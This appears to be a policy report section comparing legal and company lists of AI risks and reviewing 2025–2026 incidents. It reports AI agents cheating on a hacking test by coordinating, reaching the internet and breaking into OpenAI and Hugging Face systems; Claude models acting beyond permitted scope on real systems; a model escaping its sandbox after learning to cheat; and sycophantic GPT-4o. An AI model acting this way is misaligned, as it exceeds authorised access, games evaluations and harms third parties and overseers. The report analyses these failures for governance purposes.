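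The legislature had practical reasons to keep the law narrow. California's governor had vetoed a much broader bill in 2024, and legislators narrowed SB 53 in several ways to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee's September analysis. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and another industry group, the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. A single incident is also a clear event for a company to report. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. So the law uses much the same rule as emergency planners, and has the same difficulty with harm that builds up gradually.

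### New York's version

New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The original bill was meant to prevent events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but thought its obligations were not specific enough. Legislators then replaced much of the text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

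The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, including the single-incident condition, so the imaginary fraud would raise the same problem in both states. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some other provisions a marked departure from California's law. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risks. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law.

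Neither state's law covers biased hiring software, but Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination and similar consumer issues. For these harms, too, another law may be more suitable.

### What OpenAI added to meet the law

OpenAI is a useful test of whether legal lists make a difference because, since May 2026, it has had both the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for itself, and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

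| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Weapons | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Three tiers, mostly about biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; other parts under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Included, with no tiers |

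Europe probably deserves the credit for the return of manipulation, which is on the Code's mandatory list but not in California's definition.

OpenAI's commitments on manipulation are much less clear. For loss of control, it describes tiers of increasingly worrying ability. A model in the middle tier can do the work of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and reliably avoid detection across many kinds of test. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI has no equivalent scale for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and still favours monitoring after release. It currently estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but not of manipulation.

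OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining systemic risk is unacceptable. But without a risk tier or estimate for manipulation, neither the public nor OpenAI's own staff can easily tell when that risk has become unacceptable. The omission also fits awkwardly with the Code, under which signatories evaluate the model and estimate the level of risk for each systemic risk they identify. OpenAI's public document is a summary, and the AI Office has a right to the full version, so regulators may know of commitments that outsiders cannot see.

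Other companies have gone further. Google announced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes thresholds for manipulation and loss of control. Given the timing, the Code may have influenced both companies, though either might have acted without it.

### Frozen lists and minimum standards

The best argument for letting companies choose is that AI changes faster than legislation. California's SB 53 requires an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, but the review does not extend to the three kinds of conduct, so the legislature must amend the law to add a new danger. The law also prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so local governments cannot fill the gap.

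Europe's list is easier to change, in principle. The drafters recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. But the third draft noted that signatories would have to sign any update, and a company that disliked a new risk could refuse. The drafters also warned that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and consider what they meant for the office. Unless someone does that work between reviews, the reviews will not help much.

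Another worry is that companies will treat the legal minimum as sufficient. CSET describes the European Code as a minimum standard that could shape expectations worldwide. New York has already copied California's definition, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework based on the emerging consensus in state laws. A common standard would save companies work and stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. But if Congress adopted California's definition unchanged, the single-incident condition would apply nationwide.

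So far OpenAI has not reduced its framework to the legal minimum. It paused work on Astra because of a threshold it had set, not because a law required it. Companies still need room to act on risks before lawmakers understand them. But the case for letting companies decide the whole list is weak, because OpenAI's list would have left out manipulation.

Company and legal lists are also less independent than the debate suggests. SB 53 requires companies to publish frontier frameworks, which the major developers were already doing voluntarily. The European drafters considered whether developers or researchers had already shown how to assess a risk. That is sensible if lawmakers want rules that companies can follow, but a risk nobody has studied may then be missing from both lists.

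The best arrangement is probably a short mandatory list and a compulsory search for other risks. The European Code comes closest to this. California also has a useful rule, which requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. Lawmakers could extend that rule to risks a company considers and rejects. If a developer decided that discrimination or concentration of power was not systemic, it would have to explain why and name any law or internal policy that it thought covered the risk. Regulators could then check whether that law or policy covered the risk adequately.

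## Which omissions did events expose?

An institution can have a good reason for leaving a risk off its list and still be wrong. In 2025 and 2026, several harms occurred that AI companies had left off their lists or covered only in part, so people can now compare the companies' reasons with the results. For each harm, it matters whether somebody could have named it beforehand, which rule excluded it, and who else was responsible for it.

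### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they instead exchanged messages, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

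The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, although some refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing. Most already had the right answer but misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

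People had named this kind of harm well before it happened. In January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from the evaluation group METR, argued that a company can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI itself warned that a model able to get past sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies run untrusted software, could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

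The Preparedness Framework also applied to some internal use:

- It covered important AI agents that OpenAI used only internally, if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems.
- For models at the High level in cybersecurity, it required security controls, and also safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use.
- For models at the Critical level, it required safeguards during development as well.
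- OpenAI could extend it to other models in development if forecasts suggested a severe risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had praised the 2025 version for giving prominence to misalignment during internal use, but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

A test of a model's abilities doesn't fit clearly under any of these rules. The framework called for OpenAI to run such tests on a version of the model that would rarely refuse dangerous requests, which is a sensible way to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. But staff therefore ran some of the company's best hacking models with reduced protections, in a setting that the framework treated mainly as a source of scores.

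OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. In August, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated on the internal use of its most capable models and their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools, and did not monitor the tests that led to the break-in.

Responsibility for noticing trouble was spread across several teams. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and testing resumed, but the people leading that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand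 what it implied. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

OpenAI had a security team and a plan for AI safety incidents. But the security team looked after the network, and no one was clearly responsible for how agents behaved during a test. This was a narrow blind spot, because OpenAI had named the danger and prepared for it in other settings.

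OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, since the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had let the tests continue after the June alert.

OpenAI therefore had to change people's duties as well as its software. Besides widening its monitoring, it expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. To address one cause of the incident, it is training models to ask for help or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

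The incident also helps explain why OpenAI decided in August that the Preparedness Framework was no longer enough. The company had designed the framework mainly to establish what a model could do and which safeguards it needed before release, and it was much less useful for noticing what a model was already doing inside the company. OpenAI (2026) planned to review the investigation with the Safety Advisory Group once it was complete, but the harm had already happened by then.

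There was also some doubt about who would do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing misbehaviour, along with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Later that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with sandboxes as the main protection during research. This frame is better than one built around release because it includes the period when a model has the fewest protections.

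### Astra and the Critical threshold

In the same weeks, OpenAI handled a danger that was on its list much better. It disclosed its concerns about Astra's hacking ability within a day of deciding that the model might have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

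Because of the decision, OpenAI began monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools, and a significant number of training and testing jobs were still paused on 18 August.

Later tests supported the company's caution, as Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI built another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the incident, tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

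The short list only partly explains the slower training. OpenAI links its two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and it might have paused even without a threshold. The largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August for much the same reasons. Only the extra monitoring of Astra and the pause on Astra work that did not meet the stricter rules clearly came from the threshold.

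OpenAI also halted less development than the framework's rule might suggest. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new security requirements. Continuing may have been safe, and OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, but outsiders could not easily check whether the requirements were strict enough.

Even so, the case is good evidence that OpenAI's list of risks was too short. OpenAI had a threshold for hacking ability and acted on it quickly, but it had no threshold for misbehaviour during tests, and staff let the tests continue after a warning.

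### Claude in other organisations' tests

Anthropic found a similar gap. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards in an outside organisation's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so it may have dismissed evidence that the systems it reached were real.

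In the second case, a government body's own tests caused harm. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5 that it had run to find out what harm a model could do. It had deliberately allowed internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

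In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic had already considered how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might exploit or tamper with that organisation's systems. The same month, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen security and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it concedes: "What this work missed was evaluations". The largest gap was in tests run by outside organisations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

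Anthropic's unstated inclusion rule seems to have been to watch its own systems most closely and leave other organisations to contain their own tests. The company admits it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had made sure that a second layer would work if the first failed. By the criterion used here, this was a blind spot, although the outside testers share responsibility.

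Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. These apply to any organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. Run tests without internet access by default, and check the environment before each one.
2. Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents are more likely to go out of bounds when it can't.
3. Tell the model what it must not do, instead of telling it what it supposedly cannot do.
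4. Monitor the test as it runs, and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from beyond the period of the incidents.

More cases came to light in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, running commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

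None of these cases comes close to the catastrophic harms in Anthropic's main safety policy, and it would not be sensible to set a catastrophe threshold for an improper form. Anthropic also had other processes for watching Claude, including after-the-fact monitoring of internal coding agents, and it eventually published the cases itself. The cases therefore show incomplete coverage more than a blind spot. They are also useful as near misses, because an agent that ignores a small restriction now may later have more access.

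### Flattery and dependence in ChatGPT

In an October 2025 risk report, Anthropic covered only sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. It excluded the lesser problems of test-hardcoding, where a model writes code that passes a particular test without solving the underlying problem, and sycophancy, where a model flatters users or agrees with them against the evidence.

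The exclusion made sense for a report about sabotage, but cheating was later found to be related to more dangerous behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It was also willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic doesn't believe cheating is the only cause of such behaviour, but a company that leaves a minor fault off its list of severe risks could miss an early sign of a serious one.

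Sycophancy had already become a public problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more flattering. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's usual tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

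Sycophancy was a well-known problem. Anthropic researchers had shown in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on their preferences can encourage flattery. In its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic. The company was also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but said it had not yet made that research part of its release process.

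Ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In the same document, the company promised to keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, outside the framework. Other processes nominally covered the risk, but the Model Spec's rule had no matching release test, and the researchers' findings could not stop a launch. Release testing therefore did not cover flattery, even though people elsewhere in the company knew about it.

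The most serious allegations concern dependence. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, some over deaths and others over severe psychological harm. OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death. The complaints are the families' accounts of what happened, which are much weaker evidence than a court's finding.

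In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users, each figure represents about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the estimates don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

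They do show why a severity rule is hard to apply to a product this popular. Unlike California's law, OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require a single incident, so a chatbot's harms to separate users could in theory add up to the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened with ChatGPT, but a company that looks only for large, sudden events would struggle to find out.

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a release. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, but it did not make either one a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. This seems reasonable, since OpenAI had lacked a test for these problems that could block a release, and such a test need not be in the framework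 for catastrophes.

### Sexual images made with Grok

The rule relevant to victims of sexual deepfakes made with Grok already existed. Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X and made by xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk. From late December 2025, users asked it to edit photographs of women to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly, and some appeared to show children.

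The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total is uncertain and is not a count of pornographic images, since it includes people in swimwear or underwear, but even a small fraction of it would be a serious failure.

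This harm was easy to foresee. Researchers had been collecting cases of fake sexual images for years, and in August 2025 journalists reported that xAI's own video tool had produced topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift.

The risk framework that xAI published that same month focused on loss of control and on malicious use that could cause mass harm, such as weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A fake image of one woman is far less severe than that, and a million such images are still separate harms rather than one mass harm. California's law would exclude them for a similar reason.

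However, xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The company failed to enforce that policy, but the risk was not a blind spot by the strict test because another process already covered it.

A usage policy normally applies to what a customer does with a tool, perhaps where the company can't see it. Here xAI's own chatbot made the images and published them on a network under the same ownership. The company could have prevented this without a new catastrophe threshold by having someone try the obvious requests before launch, with authority to delay the feature if the chatbot produced the images.

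On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which reduced access but did not make the images acceptable. Five days later X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. By then the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, partly to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks before introducing Grok's features.

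The case supports the view that institutions should start from existing harms, since most of the victims had not asked Grok for anything. It also suggests that laws on online platforms can cover harms that laws on frontier models leave out, although regulators acted only after the images had spread.

### Harms that produce no event

All these harms became known because somebody could see them. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, Grok's images appeared in public, and bereaved families went to court. The harm to the rejected job applicants, or to a ministry that slowly loses the ability to work without AI, may never be noticed. If institutions revise their lists only after public failures, they will keep adding sudden harms with identifiable victims and missing gradual ones. Britain's register followed this pattern when it added a mass IT failure after the 2024 outage.

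These cases also cannot show how often exclusions fail, since they were chosen because something went wrong. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its second tier in 2025, and no known disaster has followed. The decision may have been right, the company may have been lucky, or too little time may have passed to tell. The judgments below apply only to harms and dangers that somebody noticed.

| Harm or danger | Rule that kept it out | Owner at the time | Response | Verdict |
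|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into outside systems during tests | Safeguards focused on release and large-scale internal use; monitoring focused on work thought riskiest | Security staff for the network; nobody clearly for agents' conduct in tests | Wider monitoring, clearer authority to stop runs, training pause | Blind spot |
| Claude acts on real systems in outside organisations' tests | Monitoring focused on Anthropic's own systems | Divided between Anthropic and the testers | Pause, then common rules for testers; the British institute ended routine internet access | Blind spot |
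| Claude's lesser unintended actions, reported in October 2026 | Too minor for a catastrophe framework | Anthropic's other monitoring, which was incomplete | Agencies notified, live web access cut for internal evaluations | Partly covered |
| Flattery and emotional dependence in ChatGPT | Outside the framework's tracked risks; no specific release test | The Model Spec and researchers, without a test that could stop a release | New tests before release | Blind spot in release testing |
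| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | Framework focused on mass harm and loss of control | xAI's acceptable use policy | Limits on image editing; official investigations | Owned, but the owner failed |
| Astra's hacking ability | None, because it was on the list | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leaders | Stricter security, more monitoring, delayed development | The short list worked |
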